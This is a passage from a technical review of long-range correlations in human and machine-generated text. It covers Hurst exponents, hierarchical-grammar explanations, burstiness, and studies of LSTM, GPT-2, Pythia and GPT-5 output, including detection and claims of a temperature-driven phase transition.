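The mathematics documents are lists of separate questions, so a hard passage shouldn't make a distant passage harder. Their H of 0.50 is therefore expected and suggests that the method doesn't find long memory everywhere.

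Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive that, for a stationary series with long memory, the standard deviation of a sum should grow as the number of terms raised to the power H. The second exponent should therefore equal H, but outside mathematics its measured values lie between 0.44 and 0.52, about what independent surprisals would give. The two columns differ by roughly 0.2 in almost every row, including mathematics, so at least one of the methods is probably biased.

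Short-range correlations can steepen a rescaled-range plot, especially in small windows. But rescaling each document to mean zero forces its running total back to zero at the end, which makes long sums vary too little. We can't tell from the published exponents how much each effect contributes, so the Hurst exponent of 0.70 is weaker evidence of long memory in surprisal than it looks on its own.

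### Why a chain forgets and a tree does not

The best-known explanation for power laws in text comes from Lin and Tegmark, who compared two ways of generating a sequence. One is a chain, such as a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each symbol copies the previous one with probability 0.9 and is otherwise the opposite. If 0 counts as −1 and 1 as +1, the correlation between neighbours is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.8, so at lag τ it is 0.8^τ.

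Correlations also decay exponentially in any Markov chain with a finite number of states, as long as every state can reach every other and the chain doesn't run in a fixed cycle. The transition probabilities form a matrix M, and the probabilities for τ steps ahead are the entries of M^τ. As τ grows, these approach the overall frequencies of the states, whatever the starting state was. The difference shrinks as |λ₂|^τ, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of M in absolute value (0.8 in the example). Under these conditions, |λ₂| is below 1.

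The decay is still exponential if the chain has a longer memory, because one can treat the last 1,000 symbols, for example, as a single state, and the number of states is still finite. With an alphabet of four symbols, such a chain has over 10^602 parameters. Lin and Tegmark also proved exponential decay for hidden Markov models, in which the visible symbols depend on an unseen chain. Two visible symbols can't share more information than the hidden states behind them, and the information shared by those states decays exponentially.

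A tree can generate text. It starts with one symbol, which produces two children, and each child copies its parent with probability 0.9. Each child then produces two children in the same way, and after 20 rounds the bottom row has about a million symbols. This row, read from left to right, is the text.

If the nearest common ancestor of two symbols is d generations up, the path between them has 2d branches. Their correlation is 0.8^(2d), or 0.64^d. Half of all neighbouring pairs have the same parent (d = 1), a quarter share only a grandparent (d = 2), an eighth only a great-grandparent, and so on. In a very large tree, the average correlation between neighbours is therefore

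C(1) = 0.64/2 + 0.64²/4 + 0.64³/8 + … = 0.47.

At lag 2, half of the pairs have d = 2, a quarter have d = 3, and so on. Every term now has an extra factor of 0.64. The same thing happens each time the lag doubles, so at lags 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on,

C(τ) = 0.47 · 0.64^(log₂ τ) = 0.47 · τ^(−0.64).

| Lag τ | Chain | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.00079 | 0.051 |
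| 1,024 | about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.0054 |

The chain and the tree both lose 20% of the correlation at every step. Symbols 1,024 places apart are 1,024 steps apart in the chain, but a typical path between them in the tree has little more than 20 branches. Correlation falls exponentially with path length, and path length in the tree grows as the logarithm of distance, so correlation in the tree falls as a power of distance. Lin and Tegmark simulated a binary tree with this copying probability, and the mutual information matched the power law they had calculated.

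More generally, if each branch preserves a fraction λ of the correlation, a binary tree has γ = −2 log₂ λ. The correlation is long-range in the strict sense only if λ is above about 0.71; below that, it still decays as a power law, but its sum converges. Matching the γ of 0.06 implied by C4 would require a λ of 0.98, or a copying error in only one branch in a hundred.

The tree is a simple case of a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing a symbol with other symbols regardless of what surrounds it. Lin and Tegmark proved that some of these grammars produce power laws. Others, such as those equivalent to Markov chains, don't. The argument applies to language only if correlation falls exponentially along the branches and the tree is balanced enough for distance in the text to grow exponentially with the length of the path through the tree.

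### Whether sentences have the right kind of tree

Linguists draw sentences as trees, so one can check both conditions. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, by Nakaishi, Yoshida and three co-authors, checks them on about a million parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They converted the sentences to binary trees and reduced the grammatical labels to eleven categories.

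Neither condition held. Along the branches, the mutual information between labels followed a power law more closely than an exponential (reduced chi-squared 0.11 against 1.3). The distance in words grew only as the path length to the power 0.72, so a path twice as long spans about 1.6 times as many words. In a balanced binary tree, adding two branches to the path doubles the distance. English sentences tend to branch to the right, each phrase containing the next, so words that are far apart in the sentence are usually far apart in the tree too.

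They also tested whether a context-free grammar is a good model. In such a grammar, the contents of two phrases are independent once their categories are known. In real sentences, the contents remained dependent, even for phrases far apart in the tree. All three results held for 3.4 million Wikipedia sentences and for about 82,000 sentences of Japanese, which branches in the opposite direction.

Trees that weren't converted to binary form gave similar results, so the bias doesn't seem to come from the conversion, which grouped the English phrases to the right. The distances are probably the most damaging finding for the original argument, because even exponential decay along the branches wouldn't give a power law in a strongly one-sided tree.

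Correlation in real sentences can still fall as a power of distance in words if it falls as a power of path length in the tree and distance grows as a power of path length. But the tree structure then no longer explains the power law, because the power-law decay along the branches itself needs an explanation.

Exponential decay can look like a power law when sequences are short. Nakaishi, Yoshida and their co-authors fitted a context-free grammar to the newspaper sentences and generated about 13 million trees from it. Lin and Tegmark proved that correlation along the branches of such trees eventually decays exponentially, but over the path lengths in these sentence-sized trees it looked like a power law. This casts doubt on studies that inferred hidden hierarchies from power laws in similarly short sequences of birdsong, children's speech and chimpanzee actions.

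Hierarchy could still matter above the level of the sentence, since a book's chapters, sections and paragraphs could form a more balanced tree. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* leaves this possibility open, because no collection of texts with marked-up discourse structure is large enough for the same tests.

*A quantitative analysis of concepts and semantic structure in written language* describes an experiment that rearranges the words of a book while preserving its division into parts, chapters and sections as far as possible. The power law remains after this rearrangement but disappears after ordinary shuffling. This is strong evidence that large-scale organisation matters, and some evidence for a branching process. But if words stay roughly in their original chapters, the rearranged book also keeps its topics in place, so the experiment doesn't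 distinguish a branching process from topics that come and go.

### Bursts of topical words

Altmann and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't rely on a grammar. The series for a single word or letter can have long-range correlations for two reasons. The gaps between occurrences may be extremely uneven, with dense clusters and long absences, a pattern called burstiness. Or the gaps may have similar lengths overall but be ordered so that short gaps tend to follow short ones over long stretches.

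Shuffling the gaps between occurrences keeps their lengths but destroys their order, which helps distinguish correlations caused by burstiness from those caused by the order of the gaps. In *War and Peace*, the word "prince" has γ of about 0.32, and the standard deviation of its gaps is 3.9 times the mean, compared with about 1 for words scattered at random. Shuffling its gaps hardly changes the long-range correlations, so they come mostly from burstiness. The letter "e" has γ of about 0.61 and a ratio of 0.83. Shuffling its gaps removes the long-range correlations completely, so they come from the order of the gaps.

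A simple model shows how burstiness produces a power law. Suppose each gap has a random length, independent of all the others, and the probability of a gap of length g falls as g^(−μ). If μ is between 2 and 3, the average gap is finite but the variance is infinite, and the decay exponent is γ = μ − 2. This is consistent with the theorem about Markov chains, because continuing the sequence requires knowing how long the current gap has lasted. That number has no upper limit, so a finite set of states can't keep track of it.

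Bursty words tend to be related to a text's subject. Altmann and colleagues took seven common nouns from each of ten novels and paired each noun with another word of similar frequency. The noun had the stronger long-range correlation in 56 of the 70 pairs and the more uneven gaps between occurrences in 55.

Correlations between letters seem to come from correlations between words. Altmann and colleagues replaced every distinct word in a book with a random string of the same length, always using the same string for the same word, so that the pattern of recurring words stayed intact. In *War and Peace*, this raised the average γ for letters from 0.60 to 0.67. Shuffling the real words instead raised it to 0.90, close to the value of 1 that their method gives for short memory. Correlations between letters thousands of characters apart therefore have little to do with spelling.

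### Changing topics and mixed collections

Words can occur in bursts because a change of subject changes the probabilities of many words at once. For example, more than 50 of the 67 occurrences of "instinct" in *On the Origin of Species* are in the chapter called "Instinct". Manin attributes long-range correlations between letters to slow changes in vocabulary of this kind, as summarised in *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov, 2023).

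Topic changes produce a power law only when topics have very different lengths. If every topic lasted exactly 1,000 words and was unrelated to the next, the correlation would fall steadily to zero at lag 1,000. Suppose instead that some topics last about 10 words, others 100, others 1,000 and so on, and that each longer kind contributes half as much correlation as the one before. Only topics longer than a given lag contribute at that lag, so the correlation halves with every tenfold increase in lag, which gives γ of about 0.30. If each kind contributed a third as much as the one before, γ would be 0.48.

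A text has topics of many lengths when each paragraph has a subject within the broader subject of its chapter. The explanations from changing topics and from hierarchy therefore overlap a good deal at the scale of a whole book. However, changing topics don't require a grammar that applies the same rules at every level, and the strengths need not fall by a constant factor. If the strengths don't fall that way, the decay only approximates a power law.

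Mixing different types of page, such as price lists and short stories, is another possible cause. Like the constant offsets described earlier, it can flatten a measured curve even if no document has any internal organisation. The page type is a latent variable that creates a real dependence, which a model can use because the first lines often reveal the format of the rest.

Scheibner and colleagues discuss a latent variable shared by a whole text as an alternative to direct dependence between distant characters. They point out that this variable would have to explain almost everything about the words, because the models' predictions keep improving with thousands of characters of context. This is a reason to doubt that a shared variable fully explains prediction, but it could still produce much of the small correlation between distant characters. One could measure its contribution by shuffling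 the characters within each page. This would destroy their order but keep the differences between pages, so any mutual information above the noise floor would come from those differences.

### How the exponent depends on the text and the encoding

Converting the published results to a common γ brings out how much they vary:

| Text and series | Reported exponent | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| Long C4 pages, characters | 0.12 (mutual information) | 0.06 |
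| Ebeling and Pöschel's books, letters | 0.37 (mutual information) | 0.19 |
| German Bible, letters | 1.70 (variance of counts) | 0.30 |
| *War and Peace*, "prince" | 1.68 (variance of counts) | 0.32 |
| GitHub code, surprisal | 0.79 (H) | 0.42 |
| Dickens, word ranks | 0.74 (H) | 0.52 |
| Pile, surprisal, median | 0.70 (H) | 0.60 |
| *War and Peace*, "e" | 1.39 (variance of counts) | 0.61 |
| *Don Quixote* in English, word vectors | 0.72 (autocorrelation) | 0.72 |
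| *Moby-Dick*, letters | 1.24 (variance of counts) | 0.76 |

This variation comes from both the texts and the methods. Ebeling and Pöschel obtained 0.19 from a set of books that included *Moby-Dick*, but the variance of that novel's letter counts implies 0.76. Within *War and Peace*, γ differs by nearly a factor of two between the word "prince" and the letter "e".

The *Don Quixote* figure comes from Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov, who wanted a series that depended less on an arbitrary coding of the text. They cite Amit and colleagues, who found in Bible translations that the exponent changed with both the language and how letters were turned into numbers. Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov instead represented each word by a vector from GloVe, which gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. They subtracted the book's average vector and measured the average cosine similarity between words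 at each lag. They did this for seven long works in up to five languages, and a power law fitted better than an exponential in all but one of the texts they compared.

For *Don Quixote*, γ ranged from 0.64 in Russian to 0.83 in German. Another way of building the vectors gave a range of 0.74 to 0.88. Translations keep the order of topics and change nearly everything else, so the similar values across languages support the idea that the correlations follow the subject matter.

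These values still depend on the range of lags or on the smoothing. They come from lags of 200 to 4,000 words, with the vectors averaged over 200-word windows. Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov used single words and a much wider range of lags, and they report an average exponent close to 0.2 for English texts. A pure power law would have the same slope over both ranges, so the curves may steepen at long distances.

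Altmann and colleagues give one reason to expect the slope to change with distance. A letter belongs to many words, and the words with the most persistent correlations dominate its series only at very long distances, where the correlations of the other words have faded. They estimate that "prince" would dominate the series for "e" only beyond about 600,000 characters, which is a large part of the book and far outside the range they could fit. Exponents for letters therefore describe a gradual transition, and a longer book can give a different value because it allows longer lags. A comparison between human and machine-written text has to use the same encoding, the same range of lags and documents of similar length. Otherwise, the exponents may differ for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text.

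## Whether text written by language models has the same correlations

A model trained to imitate human writing should learn the long-range correlations in that writing, whatever causes them. The earliest neural language models mostly did not. Later models write text with these correlations, and how closely it resembles human text depends heavily on the model's settings and instructions.

### Early neural models

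The first tests used the gaps between rare words. Tanaka-Ishii (2018), in *Long-Range Correlation Underlying Childhood Language and Generative Models*, explains the method with the line "Oh Romeo Romeo wherefore art thou Romeo". If "Romeo" and "wherefore" count as rare, the gaps from one rare word to the next are 1, 1 and 3. In a real text, the rare words are the least frequent ones that together make up a sixteenth of the text, so the average gap is 16 words. If rare words cluster, short gaps tend to follow short gaps, and the gaps have a positive autocorrelation. In *Les Misérables*, this autocorrelation falls as a power law with an exponent γ of about 0.30. Text generated from the novel's word pairs, in which each word depends only on the one before it, has no such correlation.

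*Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* applied this test to an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained on the complete works of Shakespeare. In Shakespeare, the correlation lasts to a lag of about 1,000 gaps, or some 16,000 words. In the two million characters that the network generated, the correlation stayed near zero at every lag, although the word frequencies were almost right. The network generated each character using only the previous 128, which is about 23 words, or one to two average gaps. By Lin and Tegmark's theorem, correlations in text written with such a fixed window should eventually decay exponentially.

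A recurrent network doesn't need a fixed window. It can carry a list of numbers, its state, from word to word and update it at each step. A simple recurrent network recomputes the whole state every time, so old information tends to fade quickly. A gated network, such as an LSTM, learns when to leave a number alone. Each memory value c in an LSTM follows

c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · (new input),

where the network sets f and i between 0 and 1 at each step. With f fixed at 0.9, half of a stored value is gone after about 7 words, and with f at 0.999 after about 700. Either one alone gives exponential decay, but many values fading at different rates can imitate a power law over a limited range.

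Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Evaluating Computational Language Models with Scaling Properties of Natural Language*, compared a wide range of models on a million words of output from each. Besides rare-word gaps, they measured how the variance of character counts grows with window size, as Ebeling and Neiman had, and they used Taylor's law. For Taylor's law, one cuts the text into equal segments and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each word's count per segment. Across the vocabulary, σ grows as μ^ζ. Words scattered independently give ζ = 0.5, and clustering raises it, usually to between 0.55 and 0.65 in human text. These are the results for models trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

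| Text | Taylor exponent ζ | Growth of count variance | γ of rare-word gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 itself | 0.62 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| Best 5-gram model (sees four words back) | 0.50 | 1.00 | none |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.50 | 1.01 | none |
| GRU (gated) | 0.52 | 1.12 | 0.52, weak |
| QRNN (gated) | 0.52 | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| LSTM (gated) | 0.52 | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| AWD-LSTM | 0.58 | 1.30 | 0.05 |
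| AWD-LSTM with cache | 0.59 | 1.25 | 0.14 |

Only the gated networks produced text with long memory. The AWD-LSTM, which adds techniques to stop the network memorising its training text, and a version with a cache that favours recent words came closest. A context-free grammar trained on parsed newspaper sentences scored 0.50 because it generates each sentence independently.

The models reproduced the correlations only partly. In the AWD-LSTM's text, the correlation between rare-word gaps falls by only 11% when the lag grows tenfold, against 53% in WikiText-2, so by this measure its correlations decay too slowly. On a smaller collection of newspaper text with a ζ of 0.56, the neural models reached only 0.50 to 0.55, and most of the word-based ones had weak rare-word correlations. The results also depended on more than the type of network. A basic character-level LSTM had a ζ of 0.50 in *Taylor's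 Law for Human Linguistic Sequences* (2018) and again in the 2019 comparison, where a character-level AWD-LSTM reached 0.54.

In an early measurement on a transformer, Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov generated one text of about 10,000 words with GPT-2 and another with S4, which uses a different architecture, and applied their word-vector method to both. The fitted exponents were 0.027 for GPT-2 and 0.045 for S4, although an exponential fitted the S4 text better. No English book had an exponent below 0.1. They conclude that these models behave like Markov chains and may not suit long texts, but a short memory should make correlations fade too fast. Here the correlations were too strong and faded too slowly, as they would in repetitive text. One text per model is also too little to establish how either model usually writes.

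### Why accurate predictions should be enough

As noted earlier, sampling from accurate next-token probabilities should reproduce the structure of human text. The reason is that the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

If a model gets every factor on the right-hand side exactly correct, then sampling one token at a time at T = 1 produces each whole text with the same probability it has in human writing. Every average over those texts is then also correct, including the autocorrelation at any lag, so the model needs no separate mechanism for long memory.

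*A Tale of Two Structures*, by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and Andreas Steiner of Google DeepMind, bases this argument on evidence that models are reasonably well calibrated, meaning that tokens given a probability of 20% appear about 20% of the time. But the argument holds only if models also give the right probabilities for each particular context, including very long ones. A model that ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated, but its text would have no correlations.

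A model's small errors on each token add up over a long text. Suppose a model needs 0.01 more bits per token on human text than the true probabilities would. Over 400 tokens the excess is 4 bits, which makes a typical human text about 16 times less likely under the model than it should be. Over 100,000 tokens it is 1,000 bits. How much this affects the correlations depends on where the errors lie, since a model that is slightly wrong about commas could still get the topics right.

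Generation adds a second problem, because the model continues from its own text. In human writing, a sentence that has just appeared twice may well be part of a refrain or a list, so it is reasonable to predict a third appearance. If a model repeats a sentence by accident, it is therefore likely to repeat it again, and each repetition makes another more likely.

Alabdulmohsin and Steiner suggest a third reason. People usually choose a subject before they start writing, so the subject causes the opening words, whereas a model has to infer the subject from the opening. In their example, 75% of all conversations are about the weather and the rest are fairy tales, but half of the conversations that begin "It is a sunny day" are fairy tales. A model given that opening will generate a fairy tale half the time. If someone had imposed the opening on all conversations regardless of subject, only a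 quarter should be fairy tales. This difference could matter for an artificial prompt, but it shouldn't when the opening comes from a real article, because the model's inference about the subject is then correct.

The argument from exact probabilities applies to a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, sampled at temperature T = 1. Lowering the temperature changes the probabilities, and so does instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests. Pretrained models at T = 1 should therefore come closest to human text.

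### Generated articles with human counterparts

Alabdulmohsin and Steiner tested this on a large scale. They took up to 1,000 human documents from each of five sources: Wikipedia, news, scientific papers, patents and US bills. Three models (Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B) wrote counterparts to them at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. There were seven ways of prompting:

- continuing the opening of the original
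- writing an outline first and then continuing
- a few unordered keywords
- many unordered keywords
- a summary
- a summary with keywords
- long excerpts from the original, in order

The pretrained models only continued openings, while the instruction-tuned versions worked with all seven. The study's public dataset contains over 240,000 articles, all generated by Mistral-7B or Gemma-2B.

Pretrained models then computed the surprisal of every token in the human and generated articles. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner dropped the first 64 tokens of each article, discarded generated articles shorter than 400 tokens along with their human counterparts, and cut the rest to 400. They estimated two exponents over scales of 8 to 320 tokens. One was the Hurst exponent H, which is about 0.65 for human text in this setup.

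The other was the Hölder exponent S, which describes how the running total of the surprisals spreads out. Following the 2024 paper by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, they looked at how much the total changes over τ tokens after subtracting the average. The probability that this change is below a small number ε falls as τ^(−S). If the surprisals are independent, the total typically moves by about √τ, so S is 0.5.

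Alabdulmohsin and Steiner interpret a low S as a sign of self-similar text, with rich detail at every scale. The definition of S doesn't obviously support this interpretation. In the textbook case of a self-similar running total, S equals H, so a higher S would mean longer memory. In their data, S and H tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.68. The comparison between human and generated text is still informative whatever S means, because both went through the same procedure.

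Among the pretrained models at T = 1, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mistral-7B came closer to human text than the much smaller Gemma-2B, no matter which model computed the surprisals. Generated text tended to have higher S and H. The ordering of the models is consistent with the idea that better prediction makes correlations more like those in human text, but a comparison of three models from different training runs can't separate the effect of size from the effects of training data and method.

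Instruction-tuned models had higher H at temperatures below 1, even when they only continued an opening, as the pretrained models did. Their S hardly changed. Averaged over all models, prompts and temperatures, the instruction-tuned models differed from human text by the following percentages, converted from the published log-ratios on the assumption that they use natural logarithms.

| Type of text | S | H | Mean surprisal |
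|---|---|---|---|
| News | +21% | +2% | −44% |
| Scientific papers | +18% | +7% | −46% |
| Patents | +17% | +4% | −41% |
| Bills | +6% | −4% | −11% |
| Wikipedia | +6% | −1% | −37% |

The differences in H are small, and for bills and Wikipedia articles they have the opposite sign. They also vary between settings by about as much as their averages. Mean surprisal differs far more, since text from instruction-tuned models is much more predictable than human text. But at these short scales, easy-to-predict and hard-to-predict passages follow one another in nearly the same way on average.

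The prompting method accounts for more of the variation in H than any other factor tested. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner measured the variation as entropy and attributed 19.7% of it to the prompting method, 7.2% to the type of text, 4.8% to the generating model, 4.3% to the temperature and 1.7% to the scoring model. Most of the variation remains unexplained. Prompting had the most settings, which tends to raise its share. They also sorted H into bins 0.1 wide, which is more than the average difference between human and generated text in any row of the table.

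More information in the prompt didn't always make the generated text more like human writing. For S, a summary of the original gave less human-like text than either loose keywords or ordered excerpts. Asking for an outline first worked better than plain continuation. The result for excerpts, at least, is easy to explain, since they supply some of the original's structure. Similarly, in the 2017 paper, Google's English translation of *Les Misérables* kept the power law of the French text.

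### Repetition and quality

Gemini 1.0 Pro also rated the generated documents from 1 to 5. Documents with a higher H got lower ratings on average, and H predicted the ratings much better than S or mean surprisal did.

Repetition probably accounts for much of this. One of the study's examples of high H comes from Mistral-7B continuing news articles at T = 0.5, a setting with an H of 0.81. After a few paragraphs about the tennis player Novak Djokovic, the article repeats one sentence about his "fine form" until the text ends. A model assigns fairly high surprisal to the first paragraphs and very low surprisal to the long run of repetitions, and this drop can raise H much as a trend does. A high H in such a text therefore doesn't mean that it has the long-range structure of a novel.

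Mean surprisal is a poor guide to quality because it also falls when a text is clear and conventional. H can mislead too, because completely random words would have an H near 0.5, below the human value, but would be worse than anything in the study. H and quality are negatively related only because models are too repetitive much more often than they are too random, as Alabdulmohsin and Steiner acknowledge.

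The ratings may be unreliable. Gemini gave the Djokovic article 3 out of 5. It detected the repetition, but counted the detailed account of his recent results as a strength and didn't flag the false claim that he had won Wimbledon in the first two months of the year. Gemini was also one of the three models that generated the text. Human ratings would show whether H correlates with quality in general or mainly with the faults that Gemini detects.

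### What 400 tokens can show

Four hundred tokens is about a page, so the study provides no evidence about correlations between distant pages, where long-range correlation in books is most striking. Scales from 8 to 320 tokens cover 1.6 decades, and each document has room for only one non-overlapping window of 320 tokens. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner describe their estimates as less accurate than those of the 2024 paper and use them only to compare texts.

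Using the same procedure for human and generated text removes only some of the error. Short-range correlations can raise H in small windows, so a different sentence rhythm in generated text could change H even if the long-range behaviour were identical. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) adds that exponents of this kind mainly capture dependence in a model's prediction errors and describe the wording only indirectly.

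Alabdulmohsin and Steiner also report that S and H stay within a narrow range for human text and vary widely for generated text. Each value describes a whole collection, such as all the news articles one model wrote at one temperature with one prompt. The human collections differ in the type of text and the scoring model. The generated ones also differ in the generating model, the temperature and the prompt, and they include output at T = 0, where repetition is most common. Some of the extra spread comes from these additional differences. It would be fairer to compare the human range with the range for one model at one typical setting.

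### Detecting machine-written text

If generated text often has unusual exponents, those exponents might help to identify it. Many detectors rely on mean surprisal, which works on text from instruction-tuned models because it tends to use predictable words. It works less well on text from large pretrained models at T = 1, which had about the same mean surprisal as human text in the study. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner suggest adding H and S to such detectors, but they didn't build one, and they warn that the exponents may be unreliable for a single document.

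That rules out the most common use, checking one essay or article. The exponents could in principle help to assess a large archive, such as everything a website has published, but they would mainly catch repetitive text, which a reader would spot anyway. The pretrained models at T = 1 whose text passes a test of mean surprisal also have the exponents closest to human values.

Detectors for single documents use simpler measures of how a text varies along its length. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) argues that the mean and variance of surprisal miss how predictability changes over a text, so its detector, DivEye, adds further statistics of the surprisal sequence. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) starts from 62 handmade features, including six measures of burstiness and a trend in perplexity, and selects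 30 for its detector. Neither approach requires text to follow a power law, so both are more practical for short documents.

### Book-length text and newer models

Few measurements exist for newer models or for very long output. The main one is in Tanaka-Ishii's *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026). Four OpenAI models each wrote 100 stories, with instructions to produce more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts. The stories ranged from about 35,000 characters for GPT-3.5 to 600,000 for GPT-5. For each model, Tanaka-Ishii drew 100 human texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books.

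The study measures repetition with the Rényi entropy of order 2. The probability that two randomly chosen blocks of m characters in a text match is Σ p(w)², where p(w) is the frequency of block w, and the entropy is the negative logarithm of this probability. Longer blocks match less often, so the entropy rises with m. After correcting for the finite length of the text, Tanaka-Ishii fitted a power of m to this rise. A lower exponent means that the text repeats long passages more often.

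| Model | Mean length in characters | Exponent, model's stories | Exponent, human texts of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35,000 | 0.347 | 0.414 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 111,000 | 0.424 | 0.406 |
| GPT-5-mini | 347,000 | 0.505 | 0.396 |
| GPT-5 | 601,000 | 0.485 | 0.371 |

GPT-3.5 repeated itself more than human authors do, and the GPT-5 models repeated themselves less. Tanaka-Ishii describes a steady increase with model size, although GPT-5-mini has a slightly higher value than GPT-5 in this fit. GPT-5 has the slightly higher value in an alternative fit that uses a power of log m. The gap between GPT-5 and the human texts is statistically clear but only about one standard deviation of the human values, so the values for many individual books overlap with those for the stories. Some of the variety among the human texts may come from differences in language, since the sample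 wasn't restricted to English.

Tanaka-Ishii interprets the higher exponents as a sign that the models refer back to established material less than human authors do. The models could also repeat less text verbatim because they vary their phrasing more when writing about the same characters and events.

These exponents can't be converted into γ or H, because they don't depend on how far apart the repetitions are. Shuffling a novel's chapters would barely change the exponents but would disrupt correlations between distant chapters. The result shows that GPT-5's long stories differ statistically from human books, but it doesn't show whether their correlations decay faster or slower.

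No one appears to have published an estimate of H or γ for book-length text by a current model, or for the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. The GPT-5 stories would be a good place to start because, at roughly 100,000 words each, they are long enough for the rare-word test that the 2017 LSTM failed and for the word-rank analysis that Montemurro and Pury applied to Dickens.

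## Whether sampling temperature drives a phase transition

Pretrained models come closest to human writing at T = 1, and their text tends to become repetitive as the temperature falls. Temperature had a similar effect on older networks. In *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts*, Lippi, Montemurro and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM on Charles Dickens novels and generated text at temperatures from 0.1 to 3.0. The text's word frequencies, entropy and long-range correlations (measured with DFA) all matched the novels best at about the same temperature.

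A best temperature doesn't imply a phase transition, because the text could get worse gradually on either side of it. In *Critical Phase Transition in a Large Language Model*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) argued that GPT-2's text undergoes a phase transition at about T = 1, and that human language resembles the model at this critical point. They repeated the analysis in a 2026 revision with Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile.

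### Correlations at low, middle and high temperature

The main experiments in the revision use the Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The model generates each text without a prompt and samples from its whole vocabulary. Nakaishi and colleagues track proper nouns because this part-of-speech tag has the strongest correlations, and they average each correlation curve over 160,000 texts.

At T = 0.4, the correlation levels off at a positive value as the lag τ grows. At T = 1 it falls as τ^(−0.2), so a tenfold increase in lag leaves 63% of it, and at T = 1.6 it falls faster. The three curves resemble those of a cold magnet, a magnet at its critical point and a hot magnet, respectively. The resemblance is weakest at high temperature, where a magnet's correlations decay exponentially but the curve for GPT-2's text at T = 1.7 still looks like a power law. Nakaishi and colleagues don't count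 this as critical, because the correlation at any given lag gets weaker further into the text.

### The integrated correlation

To separate these cases more clearly, Nakaishi and colleagues add up the correlations between all pairs of positions in a text of N tags:

χ(N) = (1/N) Σ C(t, t′) = N · Var(m),

where m is the share of proper nouns in one text and the variance is taken across texts. (They write τ for this quantity, which here is the lag.) They call χ the integrated correlation, and in a magnet it corresponds to the susceptibility.

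If 20% of tags are proper nouns and all tags are independent, the variance of m is 0.16/N, so χ is 0.16 at any length. If instead every text gets stuck in a loop, and proper nouns make up 10% of the loop in half of the texts and 30% in the other half, the variance of m stays at 0.01 however long the texts are, so χ is 0.01·N. Linear growth therefore means that the correlation never fades, which physicists call long-range order. If the correlation decays as a power law with γ below 1, χ grows more slowly, as N^(1−γ).

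In the experiments, χ keeps growing with N at temperatures up to about 1 and levels off at high temperatures. For GPT-2, it has clearly levelled off by T = 1.5. This is the main evidence for a transition, but the texts are at most 1,024 tags long, and over such a range different kinds of correlation can look alike:

| Correlation between tags | Growth of χ from N = 128 to N = 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Plateau | 8.0 times |
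| Power law, γ = 0.2 | 5.3 times |
| Exponential, ξ = 300 | 3.9 times |
| Power law, γ = 0.6 | 2.3 times |
| Exponential, ξ = 10 | 1.1 times |

An ordinary correlation length of 300 tags would give the same growth over this range as a power law with γ of about 0.35.

Constant differences between texts can also mimic long-range correlation. Because the model starts without a prompt, it may write a football report in one run and computer code in another, and χ then grows linearly even if neither text is repetitive. If linear growth is the criterion for order, the Pile's mixture of human texts would count as ordered too. Repeating the experiment with prompts that all ask for the same kind of text would show how much of the growth comes from these differences.

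A mixture of normal and nonsense texts could also explain some of the behavior near the transition. In GPT-2's texts, the share of proper nouns settles at about 10% at low temperatures and about 40% at high ones, probably because the tagger labels many nonsense words as proper nouns. The share settles within about 100 tags when T is far from 1, but takes much longer when T is between 0.9 and 1.2. Nakaishi and colleagues interpret this as critical slowing down, in which a system near its critical point takes longer to settle. But if half of the texts at such a temperature had already turned into nonsense and half had not, with shares of 40% and 10%, χ would be about 11.5 at N = 512, compared with 0.19 for independent tags. So a peak in χ, like the one they found for GPT-2 at about T = 1.1, could come from texts that turn into nonsense at different points.

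### Loops, training and other languages

At low temperatures, the power spectrum of the proper-noun series has many peaks, and their number grows as the texts get longer. At T = 1, only the peak at zero frequency grows. Individual texts are simpler than the average spectrum suggests. In one text generated at T = 0.6, the model repeats a phrase about the number of schools in the United States. The tagger splits this phrase into nine parts, so the peaks lie at multiples of 1/9. Other texts repeat every 12 or 18 tags.

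The many peaks come from averaging over texts with different loops. Loops of up to 10 tags can produce peaks at 16 different frequencies, and loops of up to 20 tags at 64. Longer texts have room for longer loops, so we should expect them to add peaks. The growing number of peaks shows how varied the loops are, but it isn't separate evidence of a critical point.

Nakaishi and colleagues used published checkpoints from Pythia's training to check when the transition appears. It begins to appear in the integrated correlation around step 100 of 143,000. The number of peaks starts to grow only around step 1,000, and before that most low-temperature texts repeat a single token, as in "the the the". Neither effect exists in an untrained network, so they conclude that both come from natural language. However, a model has learned very little by step 100. If the transition is already there, it probably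 doesn't depend on the topics, grammar or hierarchical structure that could explain long-range correlations in books.

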